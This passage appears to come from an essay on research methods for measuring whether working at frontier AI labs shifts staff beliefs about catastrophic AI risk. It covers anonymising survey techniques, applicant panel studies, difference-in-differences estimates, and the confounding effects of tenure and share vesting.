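Some evidence suggests that experts judge the quality of safeguards separately from the danger itself. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over the next five years, first assuming business as usual and then assuming practical mitigations. They gave 18 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, but only five with mitigations. The study counted more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion as catastrophic, so its figures include events far short of extinction. It also used the Delphi method,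 in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Revision can spread good arguments, but it can also encourage the conformity that a study of lab staff would be trying to detect.

Splitting the question into steps can distort the estimate. A cautious person who answers 50% at every step ends up at about 6% without ever having considered that number. The steps also leave out some routes to disaster. In interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers most often raised the concentration of power and AI progress accelerating behind closed doors, neither of which requires alignment to fail. A survey should therefore also include a question about the total probability. If someone's parts multiply to 5% but their total is 20%, the interviewer can ask what accounts for the difference.

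### Hiding the individual and counting the group

Employees may understate or overstate their worry about AI risk to match their team, and better question wording doesn't prevent this. Two older survey methods estimate how many members of a group hold a belief without revealing which ones do. Both need a yes-or-no statement, such as "I think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction."

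In a list experiment, people report only how many statements they agree with:

1. The researcher writes four harmless statements, for example "I changed teams in the past year" and "I would like to work from home more often."
2. A random half of the employees see these four. The other half see the same four plus the sensitive one.
3. Each person reports a number, never which statements it includes.
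4. The researcher subtracts the first group's average from the second's.

Suppose the first group agrees with 1.80 statements on average and the second with 2.15. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance, so the extra 0.35 must come from the fifth statement, meaning 35% agree with it. If only 20% had agreed when asked directly, about 15% of staff would be concealing the belief.

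This protection greatly reduces precision, because answers to the harmless statements add noise. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1 (an assumed figure), 1,000 respondents give a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, compared with 3 for a direct question. Matching the direct question's precision would take nearly 18,000 respondents. With the 1,334 employees who answered Anthropic's August 2026 poll, the margin would be about 11 points, or about 21 for a comparison between two equal halves of that group. The method is therefore too imprecise for studying small teams.

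Someone who agrees with all five statements on the list reveals that they agree with the sensitive one, so the list should include at least one harmless statement that few people would agree with. The method also fails if adding the sensitive statement changes how people read the other four.

In a randomised response survey, each employee tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads must say "yes" whatever they think, and those who get tails answer truthfully. If 60% say "yes", heads accounts for 50 percentage points and the other 10 come from the half who got tails, so the share who hold the belief is 10 / 50, or 20%.

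A manager who saw someone's "yes" would not know whether it was the person's own answer or the result of the coin flip. In this example, only one in three people who said "yes" would hold the belief. This method needs about six times as many respondents as a direct question for the same precision, which is fewer than the list experiment needs.

The estimate is accurate only if people follow the instructions. Some people who get heads will say "no" anyway because they dislike saying "yes" to a statement they reject. If one in ten of those who get heads did this, the total would fall from 60% to 55%, and the estimate would fall from 20% to 10%. Anyone who says "no" also reveals that the coin did not force their answer. On a team where people are embarrassed to be calm about AI risk, the researcher would need a version that forces some people to say "no" as well.

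Neither method can detect self-deception. Ben, the invented engineer whose shares made reassuring arguments seem more persuasive, is sincerely unworried, so he would answer truthfully under either method. These methods bring reported beliefs closer to what people actually believe, but they can't show where those beliefs came from.

### Why paying for accuracy fails

Economists often encourage honest forecasts by paying for accurate ones. A common rule reduces the payment by the square of the forecast's error. Under this rule, someone who thinks rain has a 20% chance earns the most on average by saying 20%.

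The rule fails for extinction because nobody would be alive to collect the payment. Suppose a forecaster who gives extinction a probability of *p* receives $100 × (1 − *p*²) if humanity survives. Only this payment is worth anything to the forecaster, so even someone who believes the probability is 50% would maximise their reward by answering 0%.

A loan avoids part of this problem. A worried employee could receive $1,000 now and agree to repay a larger sum in ten years if the world still exists. At 5% interest, the ordinary repayment would be about $1,629. Someone who sees a 20% chance of extinction within ten years should be willing to promise about $2,036, because they see only an 80% chance of having to repay. But someone with no fear of extinction who was willing to borrow at about 7.4% interest would promise the same amount, so a researcher could easily mistake an employee's need for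 cash as fear of extinction.

The economist Drazen Prelec proposed another solution in 2004, which he called Bayesian truth serum. Each employee answers the sensitive question and estimates what share of colleagues will give each answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted, so it can score them before the outcome is known. Suppose 30% say the risk is at least 10%, while the typical prediction for that answer was 20%. That answer scores the natural logarithm of 30/20, or about +0.41. The opposite answer, which 70% gave against a typical prediction of 80%, scores about −0.13. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions about colleagues.

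This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. A worried employee might expect 35% of colleagues to be worried, while a calm one expects 15%. Each believes their own view is more common than others think, so each expects an honest answer to score well.

Prelec's proof assumes a large group whose members start with the same expectations about what people believe and differ only because each has a private opinion. This assumption is doubtful at a lab where people arrive with different backgrounds and see different evidence. A $50 payment may also matter little to someone worried about losing a promotion. The method seems most useful as an incentive to think carefully about the question, alongside a guarantee of anonymity.

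Researchers can also pay employees for accurate forecasts of events that will resolve soon and bear on the larger risk. For example, employees could estimate the chance that within a year the best method for detecting deception will catch 90% of planted cases. Two people may give the same forecast but disagree about whether better detection would help prevent a catastrophe, so researchers should also ask how much each result would change a person's estimate of the overall risk. Scoring the forecasts can also show whether insiders know more than outsiders.

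### When noise looks like a change of mind

Even a person who answers honestly may say 10% on Monday and 20% on Friday because of mood, rounding or a different reading of "catastrophe". In a large group, these random errors mostly cancel out of the average, but they can make beliefs appear to change when a researcher selects people by their first answers.

Suppose that new employees average 10%, and that half of the variation in their answers reflects lasting differences in belief and half is noise. Nobody's belief then changes. The expected second answer is:

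Second answer = 10% + 0.5 × (first answer − 10%)

People who first said 22% will average 16% the next time, because many of them had given an unusually high answer. People who first said 2% will average 6%. This regression to the mean looks like conformity, which would also move both groups toward the average.

Adding a comparison group doesn't always solve the problem. In another invented case, people who join a lab average 20% beforehand and outsiders average 10%. To make the groups comparable, a researcher selects people from each who answered 15%. With the same amount of noise, the selected joiners average 17.5% when asked again, and the selected outsiders average 12.5%. Nobody has changed their mind, but the researcher concludes that the lab made people 5 points more worried.

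The simplest remedy for noisy answers is to ask everyone twice, a few weeks apart, before they start work. The agreement between the two answers shows how noisy they are, and their average is a better baseline than either alone. Comparing whole groups, rather than only people with matching or extreme answers, removes most of the remaining error. Some error would remain if people apply when their views are temporarily unusual. For example, someone who applies to a safety team a week after reading an alarming book may already be calmer by the first day of work.

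### Behaviour as a check on words

Researchers can test whether people mean what they say by looking at what they do with their money and careers, since acting on a belief usually requires more sacrifice than stating it. But actions also depend on people's values and circumstances.

Employees' savings may reveal beliefs they don't state. An employee who expects a catastrophe before 2040 has less reason to pay into a pension, and so does one who expects AI to make everyone rich by then. One who expects to lose their job to AI has more reason to save. If pension contributions fell across a lab, a researcher could conclude that staff expected something dramatic, but not whether they expected it to be good or bad.

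Donations are more specific evidence, because an employee who gives a tenth of their salary to AI safety research is probably worried about AI. Some employees, though, may give to impress colleagues who admire such gifts. Not donating is much weaker evidence that someone is unworried, since a worried person may think their own work on a safety team does more good than a gift would, or may doubt that any organisation can reduce the risk.

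Signing a public statement is a smaller sacrifice than either. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which refers to "a real risk" that AI capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control them. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. Signatories did not have to give a probability, so one might put the risk of catastrophe at 1% or at 50%. OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, which suggests that signing was safe for employees there and may even have been encouraged. Employees who did not sign may not be worried about AI, or they may distrust the government more than they fear AI.

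Support for a policy is also an imprecise measure of belief. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a recent survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone could favour this because they worry about job losses or cyberattacks, without expecting a catastrophe.

Of the behaviors that might reveal a belief, job choices usually require the most sacrifice, but the same belief can lead to opposite choices. Worry about AI led Coxon to leave Anthropic and Carlsmith to join it. A researcher who counted every arrival as a sign of confidence would misread Carlsmith's choice. Asking people for their reasons and probability estimates before they decide would help, because they have less need to justify a choice they haven't yet made.

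## Surveying applicants before and after they are hired

To estimate what employees would believe if they had never joined a lab, researchers can follow people who nearly joined. This requires a panel survey, in which the same people answer the same questions several times, and the first round has to take place before the lab chooses anyone.

### The design step by step

1. Before a lab makes any offers, a university surveys everyone who has reached the final interviews. It asks for each person's overall estimate of the risk and for the separate steps towards a catastrophe. The lab never sees the answers.
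2. The lab makes its decisions. It tells the university who received an offer, who accepted, and how interviewers scored the people it turned down.
3. The university repeats the survey 6, 12 and 24 months later with everyone, whether or not the lab hired them. People who join and then quit stay in the survey.
4. For each group, the researchers subtract the first answers from the later ones and compare the changes.

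Keeping the quitters removes selective exit, because the average then covers everyone who joined.

The first survey round is useful even without the later ones, because it splits selection into stages. Suppose outsiders average 12%, finalists 22%, people with offers 25.6% and people who accept 26% (all invented figures). Of the 14-point gap between outsiders and people who accept, 10 points come from who applied and reached the final round, 3.6 from which finalists the lab chose, and 0.4 from who accepted. If companies hire people untroubled by risk, as Kovarik suspects, the figure for the lab's choice should be negative.

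The design needs a lab willing to share its applicant lists, but Anthropic already has most of the other data required. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees' output over time, and 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on their study, says the data included employment records, staff surveys and hiring scorecards. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that part of the analysis compared 192 engineers who had adopted AI agents with 74 who had not. The adopters added much more code afterwards, though the study notes that the timing of adoption was not random. An applicant panel would make the same kind of comparison, but of beliefs instead of code.

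### Choosing the comparison group

People who declined an offer, like those who joined, wanted the job enough to apply and were chosen by the lab, so any preference recruiters have for calm or worried people affected both groups. The groups still differ in their final choice, which may have been about AI risk itself. Someone who gave up a large salary because the lab seemed reckless has a strong motive to keep believing that AI is dangerous. That would keep the decliners' risk estimates high and make working at the lab appear to reduce worry more than it does.

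Most applicants whom the lab narrowly rejected would have accepted an offer, so they and the people who joined mostly made the same choice. If the lab scores its finalists and hires everyone above a cutoff, those just above and just below it may differ by little more than chance, such as an interviewer's mood, and comparing them comes close to random assignment. This works only if the lab follows the scores. If managers overrule them for candidates who "fit", the rejected applicants may differ from those hired in the attitudes being studied. Rejection can also turn people against a lab, and anyone who plans to reapply has a reason to give answers they think it would like.

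Following both groups is worthwhile because they have different weaknesses. If they give similar estimates, a critic who attributes those estimates to bias has to explain why two unrelated biases happened to be about the same size.

### A worked example

The table continues the earlier example, in which joiners went from 26% to 20%. All the figures are invented.

| Group | Before any offer | 24 months later | Change |
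|---|---|---|---|
| Joined | 26% | 20% | −6 points |
| Declined an offer | 24% | 23% | −1 point |
| Narrowly rejected | 25% | 23% | −2 points |

A difference-in-differences estimate is the change in one group minus the change in a comparison group over the same period:

Effect of the job = (20 − 26) − (23 − 24) = −5 points

The estimate is −4 when rejected applicants are the comparison group. Surveying only joiners would have given −6, and surveying joiners and decliners only at 24 months would have given −3. The initial 2-point gap between joiners and decliners does not affect the comparison of their changes, because each group's change is measured from its own first answer.

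Some decliners will take jobs at rival labs. Suppose a fifth of them do, and that every frontier lab has the same effect on beliefs. The decliners' change then includes a fifth of that effect, so the estimate of −5 points is only four fifths of it. The full effect is −5 / 0.8, or −6.25 points. The university should therefore ask everyone in each survey round where they work.

The estimate covers influence of every kind and does not separate private evidence from incentives or conformity.

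### A before-and-after survey with no comparison group

In March 2026 the physicist Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after an event about AI and extinction. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, partly with counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people present, 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second, and the researchers could match both sets of answers for 89 people.

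*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the mean estimate among those 89 people rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. The two surveys were about an hour apart, so outside news is unlikely to explain the rise, as it could in a study that lasts two years.

Without a comparison group, the shift could have other explanations. People who have just heard a speaker argue that AI will probably kill everyone may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll, a limitation noted in the study. They may also answer differently the second time because they have spent an hour thinking about the question. If answers had risen by 2 points (an invented figure) between the same two surveys at a neutral lecture on AI, this event would account for only 4.4 of the 6.4 points. Forty people answered only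 the first survey, and if unpersuaded people were more likely to leave early or skip the second, the matched group exaggerates the shift. No one surveyed the audience again a month later, so we don't know whether the shift lasted that long.

### Parallel trends

With a comparison group, the calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that if the joiners had not joined, their average would have changed by the same amount as the comparison group's. The two groups can start at different levels. In the example, the assumption is that the joiners' average would also have fallen by 1 point if they had worked elsewhere.

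A sudden AI event is the most obvious threat to this comparison. If it raises everyone's risk estimate by 8 points, subtracting the decliners' change from the joiners' removes its effect. But suppose an AI system causes a serious accident a year into the panel, raising the decliners' estimates by 12 points and the joiners' by only 8, because the joiners had studied this kind of failure for years and half expected it. The estimated effect of the job would then be −4 points even if the job had no effect.

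In the Harvard results, estimates rose by an average of 12 points among people who had heard only a little about the subject and by 3 among those who had heard a great deal. They fell by an average of 4 among the ten self-described experts, although only two of the ten changed their answer. All had attended the same event, and their familiarity with the subject was not significantly related to their estimates beforehand. So joiners and decliners who start with the same estimate may still respond differently to the same news. The first survey should also ask how much people know about AI risk, so that researchers can compare joiners with decliners who know about as much.

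Recruiting several intakes also helps show whether a single accident caused the fall. It cannot have done so if the fall appears about six months after joining in every intake, but it probably did if the fall appears in the same calendar month in every intake. However, 华尔街见闻 reports that junior staff made up 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 and 9% in 2026, so recruits from the two years differ in experience as well as in when they arrived.

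The result also depends on whether people change their beliefs by adding points or by multiplying odds. If news doubles everyone's odds of catastrophe, a group at 10% goes to about 18% and a group at 30% goes to about 46%. The second group rises by 8 points more, even though both responded in the same way. Researchers can repeat the calculation in odds to check whether their result holds. The problem is small when the groups start as close together as 26% and 24%.

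An event can also affect joiners differently because of the job, for example if colleagues explain why an accident was less serious than newspapers suggested. This is influence and belongs in the estimate, but it looks the same as the earlier case, in which joiners would have stayed calm wherever they worked.

### Changes before the first survey

People may begin to change their minds about AI risk when they decide to apply, months before researchers first survey them. A candidate preparing for interviews reads the lab's papers, talks to friends who work there and imagines accepting. If this lowered an applicant's estimate of the risk from 30% to 26% (invented figures), a panel survey that began at the final interview would record 26% as the starting point. Researchers would then attribute the 4-point difference to selection, although the prospect of the job had caused it.

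Regression to the mean is a smaller problem here, because it affects all finalists and comparing them with one another removes much of it.

Applicants may also misreport their beliefs. A survey that arrives between two interviews looks like part of the selection process, even if the covering letter says it isn't. Armies have the same problem with personality tests. *Evaluation of warning strategies to reduce faking during military recruitment*, a study of 466 trainees in the Canadian Armed Forces, cites earlier research suggesting that applicants are most likely to fake conscientiousness, emotional stability and extraversion. Applicants to a lab that advertises its concern about safety might similarly exaggerate their worry about AI risk.

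If all finalists overstate their risk estimates by 3 points, and all stop once the lab has decided, the exaggeration cancels out of the comparison. But joiners may keep exaggerating because they now have a manager at the lab, while decliners no longer need to please it. If joiners still overstate by 3 points and decliners stop, the decliners' reported estimates fall by 3 points for reasons unrelated to their beliefs, and a true effect of −5 appears as −2. The main protection is having a university run the survey and keep the answers.

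### How many people the panel needs

Suppose that answers have a standard deviation of 20 points and that a person's answers in two rounds have a correlation of 0.7. Both figures are assumptions. The variance of a person's change between rounds is then:

2 × 20² × (1 − 0.7) = 240

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 5 points at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is:

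2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 240 / 5² ≈ 150

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. With 150 people in each group, an estimate of −5 has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The groups can be this small because the study surveys the same people in each round. With a fresh sample in each round, it would need about 500 people per group. Detecting a 2-point effect would take about 940 people per group, even if the same people were surveyed each time.

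The panel needs about 150 people per group who answer both rounds. If 30% drop out, it has to start with about 215 per group. The result will be biased if the people whose beliefs changed most are the ones who stop replying.

Joiners are easy to find, but decliners are scarcer. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), and it had tripled in size in a year, so it must have hired at least 3,500 people. If one offer in five were declined (an invented rate), those hires would imply nearly 900 decliners, and the panel would need about 17% of them to answer every survey. That is slightly higher than the 15% response rate for AI Impacts' 2023 survey, and decliners would have much more reason to be annoyed by the request than the people AI Impacts contacted.

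The two groups need not be the same size. Three hundred joiners and 100 decliners give the same precision as 150 of each. But with fewer than about 75 decliners, no number of joiners can achieve that precision.

The timing of the first survey also affects how many people must answer it. If half of finalists receive offers and a fifth of those decline, the university needs first-round answers from 1,500 finalists to obtain 150 decliners. If it surveys applicants earlier, when only one in ten will get an offer, it needs answers from 7,500. But the earlier survey would capture more of the change in beliefs that happens before the final interview.

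### Economics students and German conscripts

No frontier lab appears to have hosted a panel that surveys applicants before and after they are hired, but researchers have used similar designs to study whether other institutions change people or attract a certain kind of person.

The closest precedents test whether studying economics makes people selfish. Each semester, the University of Zurich asked its students whether they would add 7 Swiss francs to their fees for a fund that lends to needy students, and 5 francs for another that supports foreign students. *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* (Frey and Meier, 2003) analysed 96,783 of these decisions by 28,586 students over five semesters. Among economics and business students, 61.8% gave to at least one fund, compared with 68.7% of other students.

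Much of the gap existed before the first lecture. In their first decision, at enrolment, 68.0% of new economics and business students gave, compared with 72.8% of other new students. This difference was due to selection, and it came almost entirely from future business students. In the early years, when both groups took the same courses, 61% of students who later specialised in business gave, compared with 73% of those who later specialised in economics.

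The data also show how selection can be mistaken for indoctrination. In a comparison of students at different stages, giving among economists was 6.9 percentage points lower in the advanced part of the degree, after accounting for any change among other students. But many students fail the exam between the two stages, so the advanced group contained different people, much as a lab's longest-serving staff are those who never left. This difference disappeared when Frey and Meier compared each student's giving only with that student's own giving at other times, and they concluded that selection explained the gap.

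The study's evidence for selection is stronger than its evidence against influence. The within-student comparison can use only the 7,129 people who changed their decision at least once. Given the published coefficient and its uncertainty, six semesters of economics could have lowered a student's chance of giving from 50% to about 38%, or raised it to about 55%. The students also chose their own subjects, with no outside event assigning them, although the paper's subtitle calls the study a natural experiment.

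Bauman and Rose (2011), in *Selection or indoctrination*, repeated the exercise at the University of Washington, where students registering for classes could give $3 to a left-leaning activist group and $3 to a group lobbying for affordable tuition. They had records for 8,743 students from 1999 to 2002, including when each took economics. Bauman (2011), in *The Dismal Education*, reports that in a typical quarter about 5% of economics majors gave to the activist group, compared with 8% of other arts and sciences majors, and 10% gave to the tuition group, compared with almost 15% of the others.

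Bauman and Rose found selection but no significant influence among economics majors. They did find influence among students with other majors, who gave less after taking economics classes. A lab might show the same pattern. Someone who has read about AI risk for ten years may arrive with settled views, while a lawyer or an accountant who had never considered the subject may be much easier to influence. An average over all recruits would hide this difference, which is another reason to record how much people knew at the start.

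Bauman's second explanation is that the majors may have "lost their innocence in high school". Frey and Meier found that students from economics-oriented high schools were 3.9 percentage points less likely to give, but could not tell whether the schools had made students less likely to give or attracted students who already were. If the schools had changed their students, a study that began at university would wrongly count that influence as selection, just as an applicant panel would if applicants changed their minds before the first survey.

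The evidence that the classes influenced students did not settle whether the classes had misled them. In a blog post answering critics, *discuss my ny times op ed here*, Bauman quotes the paper's suggestion that students might give less to the activist group "not because students become more selfish but because they become more educated".

Outside economics, *Military Training and Personality Trait Development* (Jackson, Thoemmes and colleagues, 2012) studied young German men, some of whom entered the armed forces after school. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Military Can Change Personalities, Slightly*, about 1,300 men rated their own personalities four times over six years, and about 250 of them entered the military. The first ratings came while they were still at school. The comparison group had chosen civilian service, so the study, like a panel with decliners, compared one path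 with another rather than with doing nothing.

Jackson and colleagues found both selection and influence. Men who were less agreeable, less neurotic and less open to experience at school were more likely to join the military. After training, recruits were also less agreeable than the civilian comparison group, and the difference was still there five years later. The difference was modest. The British Psychological Society gives effect sizes of 0.32 and 0.21 for the two groups, about a tenth of a standard deviation apart. Other traits changed in similar ways in both groups, which Jackson and colleagues attribute to young adulthood. Without the civilians, a researcher might have attributed those changes to the military.

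In all three studies, people differed before the institution could have influenced them. That is a good reason to expect selection at the labs too. But the studies are a poor guide to the size of any influence there, because lab employees can hold equity in their employer, and students taking a microeconomics course have no such financial stake in their department.

### Substitutes for an applicant panel

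**Training programmes.** Some fellowships and courses in AI research regularly send people to the labs. Their organisers could survey each intake on the first day and every year afterwards, then compare participants who joined a lab with those who went to universities, government or nonprofits. Participants would have no employer to impress, and many would give their first answers before deciding to apply to a lab, so this design catches changes that an applicant panel misses. But a programme with 100 participants a year, a third of whom join labs, would take four and a half years to supply 150 joiners. Programmes in AI safety also attract people who are already worried, so the results may not apply to typical engineers.

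**Existing expert panels.** The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict events, repeatedly surveys a panel of experts about AI. Any member who moves to a lab already has answers on record from before the move, and the other members form a comparison group. This costs almost nothing if the panel already asks about catastrophe. But if 5% of a 300-person panel moved to labs each year (invented figures), the study would gain only 15 people a year. It would also miss most new recruits, who are not established experts when they apply.

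Many researchers discussed AI risk in papers, blog posts and forum comments before a lab hired them. A study could collect these texts, along with texts from after the hiring date, for a sample of staff and for similar researchers who never joined. After names and employers were removed, two people would rate how worried each author seems, without knowing which authors joined a lab. Comparing the ratings would give a difference-in-differences estimate. The study could cover many years and would not need any lab's permission.

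Researchers need to check whether the raters agree more often than they would by chance. Suppose two raters each class 80% of texts as unworried and agree on 85% of texts. If they assigned those ratings at random, they would still agree on 68% (0.8² + 0.2²). Their agreement is therefore 17 percentage points above chance out of a possible 32, which gives a mediocre Cohen's kappa of about 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement. A language model could rate far more texts, but it may recognise a well-known author even with the name removed.

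The larger weakness is that people choose what to publish. Those who wrote about AI risk before joining a lab probably cared about it more than most recruits did. After joining, they may need approval to publish or may keep their doubts to themselves, so their writing could become calmer even if their beliefs haven't changed.

The cheapest substitute for surveying people before they are hired is to ask current staff what they would have said in the month before they joined. People can remember their old opinions as too close to their present ones, or too far from them. For example, someone who thinks of the job as an education may exaggerate how naive they used to be. Anthropic has asked its engineers and researchers to make a similar comparison about their work. They reported a 50% gain in productivity from using Claude, two to three times the gain they recalled from a year earlier, and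 the estimate of that increase depends on how well they remembered the earlier year.

Researchers could measure the error by asking the recall question of people whose earlier answers they already have, such as former fellows. If these people said 26% before joining, say 20% now and remember having said 22% (invented figures), they remember only 2 points of a 6-point fall. Researchers could then multiply the changes that other employees remember by three. This correction would be rough because it assumes that everyone misremembers to the same degree. People who went through a training programme and answered its surveys may remember their old estimates better than colleagues who had never put a number on the risk.

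## Comparing staff by length of service and by shares held

Surveying current staff is much quicker than following applicants, which takes years and requires a lab's help before it hires them. If working at a lab changes people's risk beliefs, employees with three years' service should have changed more than those with three weeks'. If money changes people's risk beliefs, employees with many shares should have changed more than those with few. Neither comparison works in this simple form, because length of service (tenure) and shareholdings are both correlated with other differences between employees.

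### When worried people leave

In an invented example, a lab hires 100 people on the same day. Half put the risk of catastrophe at 30% and half at 10%, so the average is 20%. Over the next three years, 30 of the more worried half leave. That leaves 20 people at 30% and 50 at 10%, with an average of 15.7%. A survey comparing them with a similar group of new recruits would find that the longer-serving staff's average estimate is about 4 percentage points lower, though nobody changed their mind. This difference is the selective exit term in the earlier formula.

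The solution is to follow the whole cohort, meaning everyone the lab hired in the same period. The researcher asks all 100 people on their first day and again three years later, wherever they then work, and gets an average of 20% both times. If the leavers stop replying, the researcher can still compare the first and later answers of the 70 who stayed. Both sets average 15.7%, which shows that the people who stayed did not change on average, but not whether the leavers changed their minds before they left.

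A lab that never surveyed its recruits can still calculate how much departures could have changed the average. If 30 of the 100 left, and the lab knows only that half of the recruits started at each figure, the stayers' average could be anywhere from 15.7% (if all the leavers were worried) to 24.3% (if none were). A difference between new and long-serving staff of less than about 4 points could therefore be due entirely to departures. With only ten departures, the limit would be about 1 point.

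### When the recruits themselves change

Comparing staff by tenure is also misleading when a lab hires different kinds of people in different years. The invented figures below show the average risk estimate for each of three cohorts, assuming no one leaves.

| Year hired | Surveyed in 2024 | Surveyed in 2025 | Surveyed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| 2025 | | 20% | 18% |
| 2026 | | | 10% |

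Every cohort became 2 points less worried each year. But in the 2026 survey alone, each year at the lab seems to add 8 points of worry, because new recruits average 10%, people with a year's service 18% and people with two years' service 26%.

Following the cohorts gets the direction of the change right but doesn't explain it, because the world changes while people gain experience. Suppose that a person's estimate rises by *a* points for each year of service, that everyone's estimate rises by *b* points each calendar year, and that each new cohort starts *c* points higher than the last would have started in the same year. The table supplies three facts:

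Same cohort, one year later: *a* + *b* = −2

New recruits, one year later: *b* + *c* = −10

Same survey, one more year of service: *a* − *c* = +8

The equation for a single survey is the difference between the other two, so there are only two independent facts about three unknowns, and larger staff surveys would not help. The researcher needs to estimate *b* from people who lived through the same years without working at the lab. If similar outsiders also became 2 points less worried each year, *b* is −2 and *a* is zero, so the job had no effect. If outsiders did not change, *a* is −2.

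Anthropic's cohorts probably do differ in this way. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), and its headcount has since passed 5,000. Samuel Marks has remarked that concern there generally rises with seniority. This hiring history would produce that pattern even if working at the company had no effect on anyone's beliefs. The pattern would also fit with senior staff seeing more alarming evidence, and a single survey could not distinguish between these explanations.

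Very few people at a fast-growing lab have been there long. In November 2026 the investor Paul Kedrosky estimated that the median Anthropic employee had worked there for roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). Kedrosky is an outsider, but the company's growth makes his estimate plausible. Anthropic tripled its staff in the year to September 2026. It would have been half its September size nine months earlier if it added the same number of people each month, or about seven and a half months earlier if it grew by the same percentage each month. Half of the September staff must have joined after that point, or more than half if any earlier employees had left.

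By the same reasoning, at most a third of Anthropic's staff had more than a year's service. Comparing new and long-serving employees there mostly means comparing recent recruits with a much smaller group hired when it was a different kind of company. Influence that takes three or four years to develop would be nearly impossible to detect.

### What vesting changes and what selling changes

Lab employees receive part of their pay in shares that vest, or become theirs, usually over several years of service. If a quarter of a grant vests each year, an employee owns a quarter of it after one year and three quarters after three. Among people with equal grants, length of service then determines exactly how many shares have vested. If people with more vested shares worry less about AI risk, the reason could be the shares, the extra years of conversations with colleagues, or the extra years of seeing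 test results.

Vesting and selling also change different incentives. Suppose Ben, the invented engineer from the first section, received 40,000 shares worth $50 each that vest over four years. If he quits after two years, he keeps half of them and loses the other half, worth $1 million. If he stays until everything has vested and the share price halves, he also loses $1 million, because the fall affects all 40,000 shares.

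When another 10,000 shares vest, the cost of quitting falls to $500,000, but he would still lose $1 million if the share price halved. If he then sold the 30,000 shares he owns, the same price drop would cost him only $250,000. Vesting therefore reduces his financial incentive to stay, but he has to sell shares to reduce his exposure to their price.

The two incentives might favour different beliefs. Someone who can't afford to quit has a motive to believe that the work is acceptable. Someone with a large shareholding has a motive to believe that the company will prosper and that no accident or new law will stop it, and this motive remains if they resign but keep their shares. If employees' beliefs about risk changed when their shares vested, that would suggest that being tied to the job had influenced them, whereas a change only when they sold would suggest that their stake in the share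 price had.

A study of share sales measures only part of the incentive effect, since salary and career still matter to someone who has sold everything.

### Staff with equal service and unequal stakes

To separate the effect of shares from that of experience, researchers need to compare people who have worked at a lab for about the same time but have different financial stakes in it, for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. Labs create such differences when they change their pay rules.

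The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had stopped requiring new employees to work for six months before any of their shares vested. Earlier that year, it had cut the wait from twelve months to six. Researchers could survey people who joined shortly before and shortly after the December change, each four months after joining. At that point, only the later group could quit and keep some shares. Both groups would expect similar holdings if they stayed, so the comparison would isolate the effect of having to stay to keep any shares. The difference is small, though, because only a twelfth of a four-year grant would have vested after four months. The more generous rule might also attract different recruits, such as people who already suspect they won't stay long.

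Employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares in a sale that CNBC described as open to those who had held their shares for more than two years. Under that rule, people who had received shares 25 months earlier could sell them, while people who had received shares 23 months earlier could not. Two extra months of experience should make little difference by themselves.

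The cutoff, however, fell in the autumn of 2023. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, that November and reinstated him within days. Many people just inside the cutoff worked there during the crisis, while those who arrived in December had chosen to join after it. A difference in their beliefs could come from that experience or that choice rather than from the sale. Researchers could check by comparing surveys from before and after October 2025, because a difference that arose in 2023 should already appear in the earlier survey.

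A lab typically offers a recruit shares worth a certain sum, so the number of shares depends on the price that day. In a hypothetical example, two engineers in the same job each accept $1 million of shares. One starts the week before a funding round, when the price is $20, and gets 50,000 shares. The other starts the week after, when the price is $40, and gets 25,000. If the price later reaches $80, their holdings are worth $4 million and $2 million, although their tenure is almost the same.

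Kedrosky makes the related point that newer Anthropic employees may have stock at much higher prices than earlier ones. By the earlier estimate, Anthropic hired at least 67 people a week on average, so roughly 270 people would have joined in the four weeks before a price change and roughly 270 in the four weeks after. If everyone answered, and answers had the standard deviation of 20 points assumed for the applicant panel, a single survey would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points between the two groups.

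The comparison fails if recruits know that the price is about to rise and those who care most about money hurry to start first. It also fails if the lab makes larger offers after the rise to compensate for the higher price. Researchers should check whether unusually many people started in the last week at the old price. If the lab fixes the price when it makes the offer, they should use the offer date instead of the start date.

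An employee who has irrevocably pledged half her shares to charity will not get richer if that half rises in value, though she sees the same evidence and has the same colleagues as before. If personal wealth drives the incentive effect, her beliefs should change after the pledge. She may still want the price to rise so that the charity receives more, so the pledge does not remove all her interest in the company's success.

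People who make such pledges are unlikely to be typical, and some may pledge because they want to fund work on AI risk. If a lab changed how generously it matched employees' gifts, researchers could make a better comparison between people hired just before and just after the change. The two groups would probably pledge different amounts for a reason unrelated to their beliefs.

### Anthropic's stock-market listing

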